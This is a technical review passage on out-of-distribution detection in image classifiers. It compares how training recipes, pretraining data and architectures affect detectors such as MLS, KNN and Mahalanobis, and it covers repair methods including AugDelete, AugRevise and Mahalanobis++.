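Comparing transformers with each other avoids the problem of the missing network. Galil and colleagues surveyed 525 classifiers and found that some ViTs detected new classes better than every other kind of network, even at equal size. ViT-L/32 with large input images came first at every difficulty level.

Such results came only from the original ViT recipe, two later ones that also use ImageNet-21K, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. The unsuccessful recipes included DeiT, its successor DeiT III and torchvision's own recipe, and some of these used a similar amount of data. The SAM recipe was designed to work without pretraining or strong augmentation, so extra data can't be the whole explanation. DeiT and torchvision both mix images and smooth labels, so those techniques are plausible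 reasons why they failed, but Galil and colleagues say the ingredient behind the successes is unidentified.

A larger set of detectors gives a similar picture. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 networks on the usual five OOD sets. Five of them have essentially the same ViT-B/16 architecture and pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but different recipes. The table adds two other architectures of similar size with the same pretraining data. It gives FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted:

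| Network | Accuracy | MSP | MLS | KNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, original | 81.8 | 44.6 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| ViT-B/16, MIIL | 84.3 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/16, AugReg | 84.5 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 54.3 | 25.7 |
| ViT-B/16, AugReg2 | 85.1 | 55.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 54.2 |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT III | 86.7 | 55.9 | 52.0 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.3 | 41.7 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 33.6 |
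| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 43.4 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 41.6 |

With MLS, the five ViT recipes range from 33% to 52%. ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a transformer), SwinV2-B and the AugReg ViT are within 3 points of one another, even though their architectures differ much more than those of the five ViTs. KNN's results barely changed between torchvision v1 and v2 but vary by 16 points across the ViT recipes, so the stability seen with torchvision does not extend to all recipes.

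The Mahalanobis score varies most, from 25.7% to 54.2%, and Müller and Hein traced much of this to the features. The score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it assumes that their features scatter in the same way. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's own scatter deviates from this shared estimate. The deviation was 0.05 for the AugReg ViT, 0.24 for DeiT III and 0.26 for SwinV2. DeiT III has nearly the same architecture as the AugReg ViT, but its deviation is much closer to that of SwinV2, which has a different architecture, so in this case the recipe explains the difference better.

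Variation in the length of the feature vectors is a large part of the problem. In SwinV2, the lengths vary much more than the assumption allows, and the detector tends to classify images with short vectors as in-distribution whether or not they are. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the score narrows the FPR95 range of the five ViTs to between 27.5% and 38.2%, which removes more than half of the spread between recipes without changing the networks.

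The ranking of detectors can reverse on a single architecture when the training recipe changes, so a claim that ResNet-50 suits a particular detector needs to specify the recipe. The ResNet-50 in the same comparison has an accuracy of 80.9%, like torchvision v2, and on it the energy score accepts 95.9% of OOD images while Mahalanobis accepts 49.5%. On a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, energy accepts 47.3% and Mahalanobis 95.5%.

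### What 296 vision transformers show

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, studied recipes for a single kind of network more systematically. They took 222 ViTs from Steiner and colleagues, who had varied augmentation, weight decay and dropout during training. Some had been trained only on ImageNet-1K, and others had been trained first on ImageNet-21K. All were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates.

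The remaining 74 started from CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with their captions. Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K with different augmentations, learning rates, and amounts of mixup and smoothing. They had also averaged the weights of several fine-tuned networks into what they call soups.

The OOD images came from NINCO and 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours. A good detector should reject both kinds, but detectors that did well on one often failed on the other.

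Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, those that classified better also detected NINCO images better with MLS (rank correlation 0.88). Stronger augmentation improved both classification and detection, and dropout also tended to help. Mahalanobis reached lower error rates on NINCO than MLS, but many networks that did well on NINCO with Mahalanobis failed on the synthetic images, some with an FPR95 above 65%.

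**ImageNet-21K.** With MLS, every ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 close to zero on the synthetic images and between 43% and 62% on NINCO. With Mahalanobis, FPR95 ranged from 29% to 52% on NINCO, including the lowest NINCO figures in the study, but from 0% to 83% on the synthetic images.

For CLIP, Mahalanobis and most other feature-based detectors worked badly, often with an FPR95 above 90%. MLS was the best choice, and all networks with strong RandAugment did fairly well with it on the synthetic images. Accuracy predicted detection performance poorly, and model soups had no consistent advantage.

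The results for networks trained only on ImageNet-1K seem to conflict with those for ResNet-50, because Steiner and colleagues' stronger augmentation levels combine RandAugment with mixup. The likely explanation is that a ViT trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K overfits badly without regularization, and preventing this could help more than the mixed labels hurt. Since the levels change RandAugment and mixup together, we can't tell from the 0.88 whether mixup itself helps. The CLIP networks could have provided a cleaner test because their mixup and smoothing varied separately, but Müller and Hein draw no conclusion about either.

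Their best-controlled result concerns the learning rate. They had 27 versions of ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, each fine-tuned twice, and the two results differ in nothing except the learning rate. One pair had these figures, again as FPR95:

| Learning rate | Accuracy | NINCO, MLS | NINCO, Mahalanobis | Synthetic, MLS | Synthetic, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.5 | 46.5 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
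| 0.03 | 83.9 | 46.7 | 34.1 | 0.1 | 48.1 |

The higher learning rate barely changes four of the columns, but with Mahalanobis it makes nearly half of the synthetic images pass as familiar. Across the collection, all 27 networks with a learning rate of 0.03 accepted at least 27% of the synthetic images with Mahalanobis. At 0.01, the 14 networks pretrained with the larger weight decay all accepted 1% or less. With the smaller weight decay, the share accepted at 0.01 ranged from 0% to 57%.

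Feature length is probably the cause again. Images with little variation, such as a plain colour, tend to produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors, which the Mahalanobis score can wrongly rate as in-distribution. Testing on NINCO alone would not have revealed this failure, or shown that a less commonly suspected setting can matter as much as mixup or smoothing.

### Vision transformers trained on the same data as ResNet-50

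To check whether their ResNet-50 results hold for other architectures, Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The recipes were AugReg, DeiT, SAM and masked autoencoding, which is pretraining in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of an image. The four networks were more accurate than many of the ResNets but did not detect OOD images better. KNN, GRAM and a variant of Mahalanobis still worked well, but detectors that reshape activations did much worse.

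The last finding may be due more to architecture than to recipe. ReAct and ASH rely on ResNet-50's activation pattern, which arises partly because the network sets negative features to zero. A ViT's features can be negative, so it lacks this pattern whatever the recipe. But ASH worked better on both Swin-T and ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 v2, so a recipe can evidently disrupt the pattern at least as badly as a change of architecture. The check supports the general warning that accuracy doesn't ensure detection, but it used only one network per recipe, so it can't measure how much of the difference from ResNet-50 comes from the architecture.

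### How much pretraining data adds

The 2025 comparison by Müller and Hein contains ten networks in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one trained only on ImageNet-1K. These are five of the pairs, with FPR95 in per cent:

| Network | MLS, 1K only | MLS, with 21K | KNN, 1K only | KNN, with 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.2 | 37.3 | 58.7 | 37.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 60.5 | 35.3 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
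| ViT-B/16, AugReg | 60.1 | 34.6 | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT III | 64.4 | 52.0 | 66.1 | 40.2 |
| ViT-S/16, DeiT III | 52.2 | 54.4 | 69.8 | 49.8 |

Across all ten pairs, pretraining lowers FPR95 with MLS by an average of 21 points, which is more than the range across the five ViT-B/16 recipes. The small DeiT III network is the only one that gets worse with MLS, and even it improves by 20 points with KNN.

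Part of this gain arises because SSB-hard consists of classes from ImageNet-21K, which aren't new to a network pretrained on that collection. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) similarly noted that a ViT that departed from the trend of their other networks had been pretrained on data that included the supposedly unseen classes.

Contamination explains only part of the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21K. On synthetic images, MLS is almost perfect for ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K but not for all those trained on ImageNet-1K, even though neither dataset has a noise class. A large dataset isn't enough by itself, since the CLIP networks were trained on far more images than ImageNet-21K contains and often did little better than networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Supervised training on many classes seems to help, though partly because it makes the networks familiar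 with the test.

### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

Many researchers have assumed that a better classifier is automatically a better detector. The best-known evidence comes from Vaze and colleagues, who studied open-set recognition, in which a classifier must recognise its own classes and reject new ones. On small datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, the two correlations were 0.99 and 1.00.

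Their theoretical argument is based on calibration. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a classifier's probabilities are correct, so a classifier with a lower test error should also be better calibrated. If low confidence indicates that an image is unfamiliar, a stronger classifier should be better at detecting unfamiliar images.

Modern recipes undermine the first step. With smoothed or mixed labels, the loss is no longer lowest at the correct probabilities, and a network can become more accurate but worse calibrated, as happened with torchvision v2. The second step is also weak, because a network calibrated on known classes can still be confident on new ones.

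Galil and colleagues found a weaker but still clear relationship in their 525 networks, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC with MSP. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. Correlations shrink when the range of one variable narrows, so this drop is no evidence that the relationship weakens among the most accurate networks. If accuracies followed a bell curve and the relationship were equally strong everywhere, selecting the top fifth would by itself reduce 0.65 to about 0.37.

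With the architecture fixed, Krumpl and colleagues found almost no overall relationship between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection (rank correlation 0.04). Detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline's accuracy (0.38) and got slightly worse beyond it (−0.08). They also cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) as reporting a negative correlation at large scale, and they attribute that result to a narrow set of networks.

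The coefficients of Krumpl and colleagues look small partly because they cover every combination of network, detector and OOD category, and most of the variation in AUROC has nothing to do with the network. Their published average for each network gives much stronger correlations:

| ResNet-50 networks | Number | Rank correlation of accuracy and mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 15 | +0.96 |
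| Baseline accuracy or higher | 27 | −0.58 |
| The same, without mixup, CutMix and the ten modern recipes | 15 | +0.07 |

The decline in detection beyond the baseline is substantial, but almost all of it comes from 12 networks. Among the rest, accuracy doesn't predict detection performance. The recipes that produce the highest accuracies on ResNet-50 also tend to harm detection, so higher accuracy itself doesn't seem to cause the decline.

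All these results can be true together, because networks become more accurate for different reasons:

- Greater capacity usually improves both accuracy and detection. ResNets differ mainly in depth, which would explain the nearly perfect correlation within that family. Galil and colleagues likewise found that larger networks detected better within several families, with rank correlations of 0.79 for ResNets, 0.91 for ViTs and 0.94 for Swins, though in three other families larger networks did worse.
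- ImageNet-21K pretraining also tends to improve both, and many of the most accurate networks in a public collection have it.
- Adversarial training lowers both, which produces the rising part of the pattern for ResNet-50.
- Smoothing and mixing raise accuracy and lower AUROC with many detectors.

The models in a survey across architectures differ widely in capacity and pretraining, so the correlation between accuracy and OOD detection performance is positive. In a study of one architecture and one dataset, only the recipe can change accuracy, and the correlation depends on which recipes the study includes.

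The small-scale correlation of 0.95 also reflects differences in difficulty between the datasets, which range from handwritten digits to a 20-class subset of TinyImageNet. An easy dataset produces high accuracy and high AUROC with any method, so pooling the datasets would give a strong correlation even if better classifiers had no advantage on any one of them. Vaze and colleagues have separate evidence from TinyImageNet, where longer training, better augmentation and ensembling each improved both measures. Their improved recipe also includes label smoothing, but the success of the whole recipe doesn't show that smoothing helped.

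The choice of detector adds to the disagreement between the surveys. Galil and colleagues relied mainly on MSP, which lost only 3.6 points between torchvision v1 and v2. Krumpl and colleagues found a steep decline for SCALE and ReAct, a negligible one for GEN and GRAM, and none for KL-matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with typical ones for each class. If they had tested only GEN, they would have seen detection improve with accuracy and then level off.

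Pooling networks trained with different recipes can reverse the correlation between accuracy and OOD detection. Among the five v1 networks of Xiong and colleagues, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC with MLS is +0.6, though five networks are too few to establish a trend. Adding the v2 networks, which use a second recipe, changes the correlation to −0.58 across all ten.

Accuracy and OOD detection are also negatively related across the five ViT-B/16 recipes pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The least accurate has the lowest FPR95 with MLS, and the most accurate has the highest. But for ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K, better recipes improved both accuracy and detection. So there is no general rule even with the architecture fixed, and users have to test a network to know how well it detects OOD images.

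### Does the recipe matter more than the architecture?

For MLS and energy-based scores, the evidence favours the training recipe over the architecture as the explanation for differences in performance. This evidence comes from five convolutional architectures trained with the same two recipes, and it fits the differences between ViTs. The learning-rate pairs, which are free of confounding, show that the recipe can also determine whether Mahalanobis works at all.

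Recipe does not always matter more than architecture, since architecture has the larger effect with GEN. The torchvision comparison also uses an unusually harmful recipe and a plain one, but tests them only on convolutional networks. A milder recipe and more varied architectures could give the opposite result. Where pretraining data differs, it may have a larger effect than either recipe or architecture.

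Architecture and recipe aren't fully separable in practice. A ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K needs strong augmentation to classify well, whereas a ResNet-50 does reasonably well without it. Part of the apparent recipe effect in published transformers is therefore an indirect effect of the architecture. Someone choosing between two downloadable networks can compare them as they are, but someone claiming that attention makes networks better or worse at detection needs to distinguish the effects of architecture and recipe.

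### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment would train every architecture with every recipe. Four architectures of similar size would do, for example ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ViT-S. Since a ViT trains poorly with the plain v1 recipe, each architecture should keep its own suitable optimiser and the same strong label-preserving augmentation throughout. Only the labels and the mixing would change:

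| | No mixing | Mixup and CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary labels** | recipe 1 | recipe 2 |
| **Smoothed labels** | recipe 3 | recipe 4 |

Each combination would need a version with pretraining and one without. The pretraining collection should exclude every class in the OOD test sets, so that a network can't detect those classes just because it has already seen them. With three random seeds, this comes to 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 networks. Saving each network at several points would allow comparisons at equal accuracy as well as at the end of training.

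The detectors should include at least MSP, MLS, GEN, KNN and Mahalanobis with and without scaled features, and the test sets should include both NINCO and synthetic images. An analysis of variance could then estimate how much of the variation in each detector's performance is due to architecture, label treatment and pretraining, with differences between seeds showing how much is due to chance.

The most informative cell is a ViT trained with ordinary labels and no mixing. If its MLS results are well above those of the same ViT trained with smoothing and mixing, as they are for ResNet-50, much of the apparent weakness of transformers comes from their recipes. If the results are about the same, the weakness comes from the architecture or something else in how transformers train. Fine-tuning a single pretrained ViT with the four recipes would take much less compute as a first test, but it would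 miss any effect that smoothing and mixing have earlier in training.

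## What can be done when a model's training has harmed detection?

Users of a network trained on mixed images and smoothed labels can retrain its last layer, retrain its features with a better recipe, or switch to a detector that depends less on the training recipe. For torchvision's v2 ResNet-50, switching from MLS to GEN recovers most of the lost AUROC without any training. Retraining the last layer repairs most detectors that use logits, but with MLS, FPR95 returns to about its v1 level only if the features change too.

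### Retraining only the last layer

Xiong and colleagues found that smoothing and mixing damage the logits more than the features. Their method AugDelete therefore keeps the feature extractor and retrains only the weights W and biases b of the last layer:

1. Pass the training images through the network once and store their penultimate features f.
2. Draw batches of stored features with their original, unsmoothed and unmixed labels.
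3. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss and update W and b by gradient descent.
4. Repeat for 15 epochs, then use the new last layer in place of the old one.

Training only the last layer is ordinary logistic regression, because the features are fixed. In a ResNet-50, this changes about 2 million of the roughly 25 million weights, and the features of all ImageNet-1K training images take up about 10 gigabytes. Xiong and colleagues found that training on 10% of the images gave much of the gain, and that the gain levelled off at 20% to 30%. The method needs labelled images of the training classes but no OOD images.

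The effect on ResNet-50 depends on the detector. These are AUROC figures in per cent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD:

| Detector | v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | 83.10 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 57.01 | 83.10 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |

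Accuracy drops only from 80.92% to 80.31%, so the network keeps most of its advantage over v1's 76.18%. KNN's result can't change, because KNN never uses the last layer. NNGuide remains 9 points below its v1 result. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to damaged features, but that can't be the whole explanation, because KNN uses the same features and lost less than a point between v1 and v2. NNGuide multiplies an energy score by a similarity score, and on the repaired network the product does worse than either energy or KNN alone.

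The method also works on other architectures. The table gives results with MLS; torchvision has no v1 weights for the last three:

| Network | AUROC, v1 | AUROC, v2 | AUROC, AugDelete | FPR95, v1 | FPR95, AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 63.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 84.5 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 83.9 | 67.4 | 80.3 | 54.6 | 74.3 |
| RegNet | 83.4 | 75.3 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 75.3 |
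| MobileNetV2 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ConvNeXt | – | 80.5 | 84.1 | – | 56.4 |
| Swin-T | – | 80.2 | 86.0 | – | 53.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 75.9 | 85.9 | – | 50.1 |

Accuracy falls by about 0.6 points or less, except for MobileNetV2, which loses 2 points and ends up less accurate than its v1 version.

The two transformers did worse than the v1 ResNet-50 with their original last layers but beat it by about 3 points with the new ones, so much of their apparent weakness with MLS came from how those original last layers were trained. A transformer with a new last layer is the closest available substitute for a plainly trained one, though its features still come from the modern recipe.

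Extra training of the last layer doesn't help in itself. When Xiong and colleagues applied AugDelete to a v1 network as a control on ImageNet-200, AUROC fell from 87.0% to 86.7%. AugDelete also leaves some damage in the features. In the same experiment, it recovered only 0.9 of the 3.0 points lost to label smoothing and 0.7 of the 1.9 lost to mixup and CutMix together, but 4.4 of the 5.0 lost with the complete v2 recipe. Label smoothing hardly harmed KNN, which removes the lengths of the feature vectors. The remaining damage may therefore be in those lengths, which affect the logits, but nobody has measured this.

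On timm's A1 ResNet-50, AugDelete did more than undo the harm. It raised AUROC with GEN from 84.1% to 89.6%, well above the v1 network's best result in the table above. This is a single network, and Xiong and colleagues call their timm results preliminary.

### Why AUROC recovers and FPR95 does not

With MLS, the repaired ResNet-50 matches v1 in average AUROC but has an FPR95 of 63.1%, compared with 53.0%. Part of the reason is that the average combines a gain and a loss:

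| | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 76.5 | 89.6 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
| v2 with AugDelete | 78.7 | 87.5 | 70.1 | 56.2 |

The repaired network is about 2 points better than v1 on near-OOD images and 2 points worse on far-OOD images. Most of the remaining FPR95 gap is on far-OOD images.

The two measures also weigh errors differently. Xiong and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol, so their FPR95 is probably the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. A few OOD images with very high scores can then force the threshold up. Suppose four familiar images score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and there are 20 OOD images:

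| OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| eight at 15, twelve at 5 | 0.90 | 25% |
| one at 60, one at 50, eighteen at 5 | 0.90 | 100% |

In both rows, an OOD image scores higher than a familiar one in eight of the 80 pairs. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD images, the threshold in the first row must be just above 15, which flags one familiar image. In the second row it must be just above 50, which flags all four.

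AugDelete therefore seems to put most pairs in the right order but leave some OOD images with very high logits. This affects MSP less, with an FPR95 of 60.5% on the repaired network and 58.6% on v1.

Some of the high scores come from the features. When Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole v2 ResNet-50 for 15 epochs without the augmentations, far-OOD FPR95 dropped to 45.5%, about 11 points lower than with AugDelete. They call the gains from fine-tuning everything marginal, which is true of AUROC but not of far-OOD FPR95. On Swin-T, however, fine-tuning the whole network gave a lower average AUROC than AugDelete (82.5% versus 86.0%) and lower accuracy.

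### Changing the recipe

AugRevise, also from Xiong and colleagues, changes how the features themselves are learned. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and trains on both clean and mixed images, as RegMixup does. It also adds a separation loss, then retrains the last layer with AugDelete.

The separation loss treats mixed images as stand-ins for OOD images. Xiong and colleagues found that MLS had more trouble telling blends from real OOD images as the mixing weight approached one half. If the network learns to score such blends below clean images, it may also score real OOD images lower. For a clean image with logits v and a mixed one with logits v_mix, the loss is:

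```
m    = max(λ, 1 − λ)
P_λ  = m / (m + 1)
P_v  = Σ exp(v_mix) / ( Σ exp(v) + Σ exp(v_mix) )
L_vs = −P_λ log P_v − (1 − P_λ) log(1 − P_v)
```

It is lowest when P_v equals P_λ, which means:

```
Energy(clean) − Energy(mixed) = log(1/m)
```

For an even blend, λ = 0.5, so m is 0.5 and the target P_λ is 1/3. The sum of exponentials for the blend should then be half that of the clean image, which makes its energy lower by log 2, or about 0.69. If the clean image has an energy of 20, the blend should have an energy of 19.31. At λ = 0.9 the target difference is 0.11, and it shrinks to zero as the blend becomes a pure image.

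Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio between the top logits, which would put the blend's top logit at 10 if the clean image's were 20. Their formula sets a much smaller gap. That gap is also a target rather than a minimum, so if the energies differed by 2, P_v would be 0.12 and the loss would push them closer together.

Even a small target could matter because cross-entropy leaves the overall level of the logits free. The separation loss ties the level for mixed images to the level for clean ones. In a test on ImageNet-200, it made the result much less sensitive to the strength of mixing. The figures are AUROC with MLS, where the plain recipe scores 87.0%:

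| α | Clean and mixed images | With the separation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.5 | 87.3 |
| 1 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 87.7 |

The low figures in the middle column seem to conflict with the finding that clean images remove mixup's harm. Ordinary mixup at α = 0.2 scored 86.5% without clean images. The runs in the middle column may also include CutMix, but mixup and CutMix together still scored 85.1%. Clean images apparently help reliably only when the blends are strong, unless something else controls the logits.

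Xiong and colleagues compared AugRevise with RegMixup and with LogitNorm, which divides the logits by the length of the logit vector during training, so that the network can't reduce its loss just by making all logits larger. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95:

| Training and detector | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, MLS | 80.4 / 56.1 | 87.0 / 46.9 | 83.0 / 53.0 |
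| LogitNorm, MSP | 80.0 / 58.3 | 87.9 / 40.3 | 83.1 / 49.9 |
| RegMixup, MSP | 79.9 / 56.8 | 87.5 / 49.6 | 81.7 / 57.1 |
| AugRevise, MSP | 82.5 / 52.1 | 87.9 / 41.7 | 84.8 / 49.1 |
| AugRevise, MLS | 83.7 / 50.9 | 87.9 / 41.7 | 84.8 / 49.1 |
| AugRevise, NNGuide | 84.5 / 49.5 | 89.3 / 37.6 | 87.2 / 43.6 |

AugRevise is also the most accurate of the three methods on every dataset, with 82.1% on CIFAR-100 against 79.3% for RegMixup and 76.3% for LogitNorm. Its lead in detection is less consistent. On ImageNet-200, LogitNorm has nearly the same AUROC and a slightly lower FPR95. On ImageNet-1K, AugRevise with MLS is 4.6 points ahead of LogitNorm on near-OOD but 1.2 points behind on far-OOD.

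The choice of detector also makes RegMixup look worse than it is on CIFAR-100. In a separate test with MLS, Xiong and colleagues report 82.3% for RegMixup, only 1.4 points below AugRevise. On ImageNet-1K, AugRevise beats plain v1 training by just half a point when both networks use NNGuide as the detector. The main achievement of AugRevise is therefore to combine v1-level detection with higher accuracy.

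How much accuracy it can keep on ImageNet-1K is uncertain. The AugRevise ResNet-50 reached 77.7%, 3.2 points less than v2, but it trained for 100 epochs instead of 600. On ImageNet-200, with 200 epochs for both, AugRevise matched v2's accuracy of 88.1% and raised AUROC from 82.0% to 88.3%. Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the published v2 network with AugRevise for ten epochs, which gives a middle option:

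| ResNet-50 | Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | MLS | 76.2 | 83.0 | 53.0 |
| v2 | MLS | 80.9 | 72.8 | 84.8 |
| v2 | KNN | 80.9 | 79.9 | 55.1 |
| v2, last layer retrained | MLS | 80.3 | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| v2, all layers fine-tuned on plain images | MLS | 80.1 | 83.7 | 58.1 |
| v2, fine-tuned with AugRevise | MLS | 79.9 | 84.6 | 54.0 |
| AugRevise from scratch | MLS | 77.7 | 84.8 | 49.1 |

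Ten epochs of AugRevise bring nearly all of the AUROC gain of retraining from scratch and lower v2's accuracy by only one point. This looks like the best compromise in the table for anyone able to fine-tune the whole network, although the evidence comes from only one network.

### Choosing a detector that depends less on the recipe

Krumpl and colleagues recommend the detectors that lead the established benchmarks for plainly trained networks. For networks trained with modern recipes or strong regularisation, they recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis. Relative Mahalanobis takes an image's distance from its closest class and subtracts its distance from the training set as a whole. If none of these detectors suits the application, they recommend testing detectors on the network itself.

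The best method also depends on which OOD images are expected. On the v2 ResNet-50, KNN without any retraining has a far-OOD FPR95 of 36.7%, much better than the 56.2% of MLS after AugDelete. But KNN's near-OOD AUROC is only 70.8%, compared with 78.7% for MLS after AugDelete. GEN isn't among the recommended methods, but its average AUROC of 82.5% on the unmodified v2 network is higher than KNN's and almost as high as that of MLS after AugDelete.

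**Normalised Mahalanobis.** Another approach is to repair the detector. Müller and Hein call their version with features scaled to length 1 *Mahalanobis++*. It estimates the class means μ_c and the shared covariance matrix Σ from the scaled features too:

```
z     = f / ‖f‖
score = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)
```

Normalising the features lowers the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 over 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, and improves all but three of them. It also helps on synthetic images such as plain colours, where the score fails a test set if it accepts at least 10% of the images as in-distribution. Of 17 synthetic test sets, the ordinary score failed 5 with a ConvNeXt V2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP transformer. With normalised features, it failed none.

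Two of the three exceptions are AugReg ViTs, whose feature lengths already vary little. The third is a ResNet-50 with the accuracy of torchvision v2. The table compares it with five other networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The other two ResNets also match the accuracy of torchvision's v2 weights, and the standard recipes of the last three networks include mixup and CutMix. FPR95 is here the share of OOD images accepted:

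| Network | Mahalanobis | Normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.4 | 38.3 | 51.8 | 64.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.2 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 47.9 | 40.1 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| DeiT III, ViT-B/16 | 51.5 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 45.0 |

Normalisation helps the ordinary Mahalanobis score on five of these six networks, so mixing during training doesn't prevent normalisation from working. But normalisation makes the relative Mahalanobis score much worse on all three ResNets. Even without normalisation, the relative score does worse than the ordinary one on these ResNets, so it isn't a safe choice for every modern training recipe. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mixup, because no two of the networks differ only in whether they used it.

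**Earlier layers.** GRAM's stability across training recipes suggests that layers before the last few contain useful information that training disturbs less. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) selected informative intermediate layers and combined them with the final one. This improved on the best existing training-free detectors by up to 10% on far-OOD and over 7% on near-OOD, across several architectures and training objectives. These are maximum gains, so a typical network may benefit less.

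Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined both ideas on CIFAR-10, using a Mahalanobis score and normalised features from two depths of a ResNet-18. The average AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 89.7% for KNN. However, the small additional network that produces the final score was trained on house-number images from SVHN, and one of the three test sets consisted of other SVHN images. The recipe also didn't include mixup, so the result is little evidence about repairing a network trained with it.

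### What an evaluation should report

A result for "ResNet-50" is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which ResNet-50 it was. An evaluation should therefore name the exact checkpoint and its training recipe, and test several recipes for each architecture.

It should also tune each detector's settings separately for each network, as Krumpl and colleagues did, and describe the images used for tuning. It should report near-OOD and far-OOD results in separate columns, with both AUROC and FPR95, because AugDelete can appear to repair detection fully or only partly depending on which result is used.

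Current benchmarks only partly meet these requirements. OpenOOD includes networks trained with several augmentations, and its protocol tunes detectors on a validation set with both ID and OOD images. But Xiong and colleagues observe that nearly all of its leading detectors rely on torchvision v1 weights. Krumpl and colleagues had to add their 56 networks to the OpenOOD software, and they call for benchmarks that cover many training strategies. Müller and Hein's 44 networks cover far more recipes, but networks trained with different recipes usually differ in architecture and pretraining data too.

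Testing a new detector on several architectures can show that it works only on ResNets, but not that it works only with a particular training recipe. Adding the torchvision v2 and timm A1 weights to the usual v1 ResNet-50 would be an easy first check, because all three sets of weights are public, so no training is needed.
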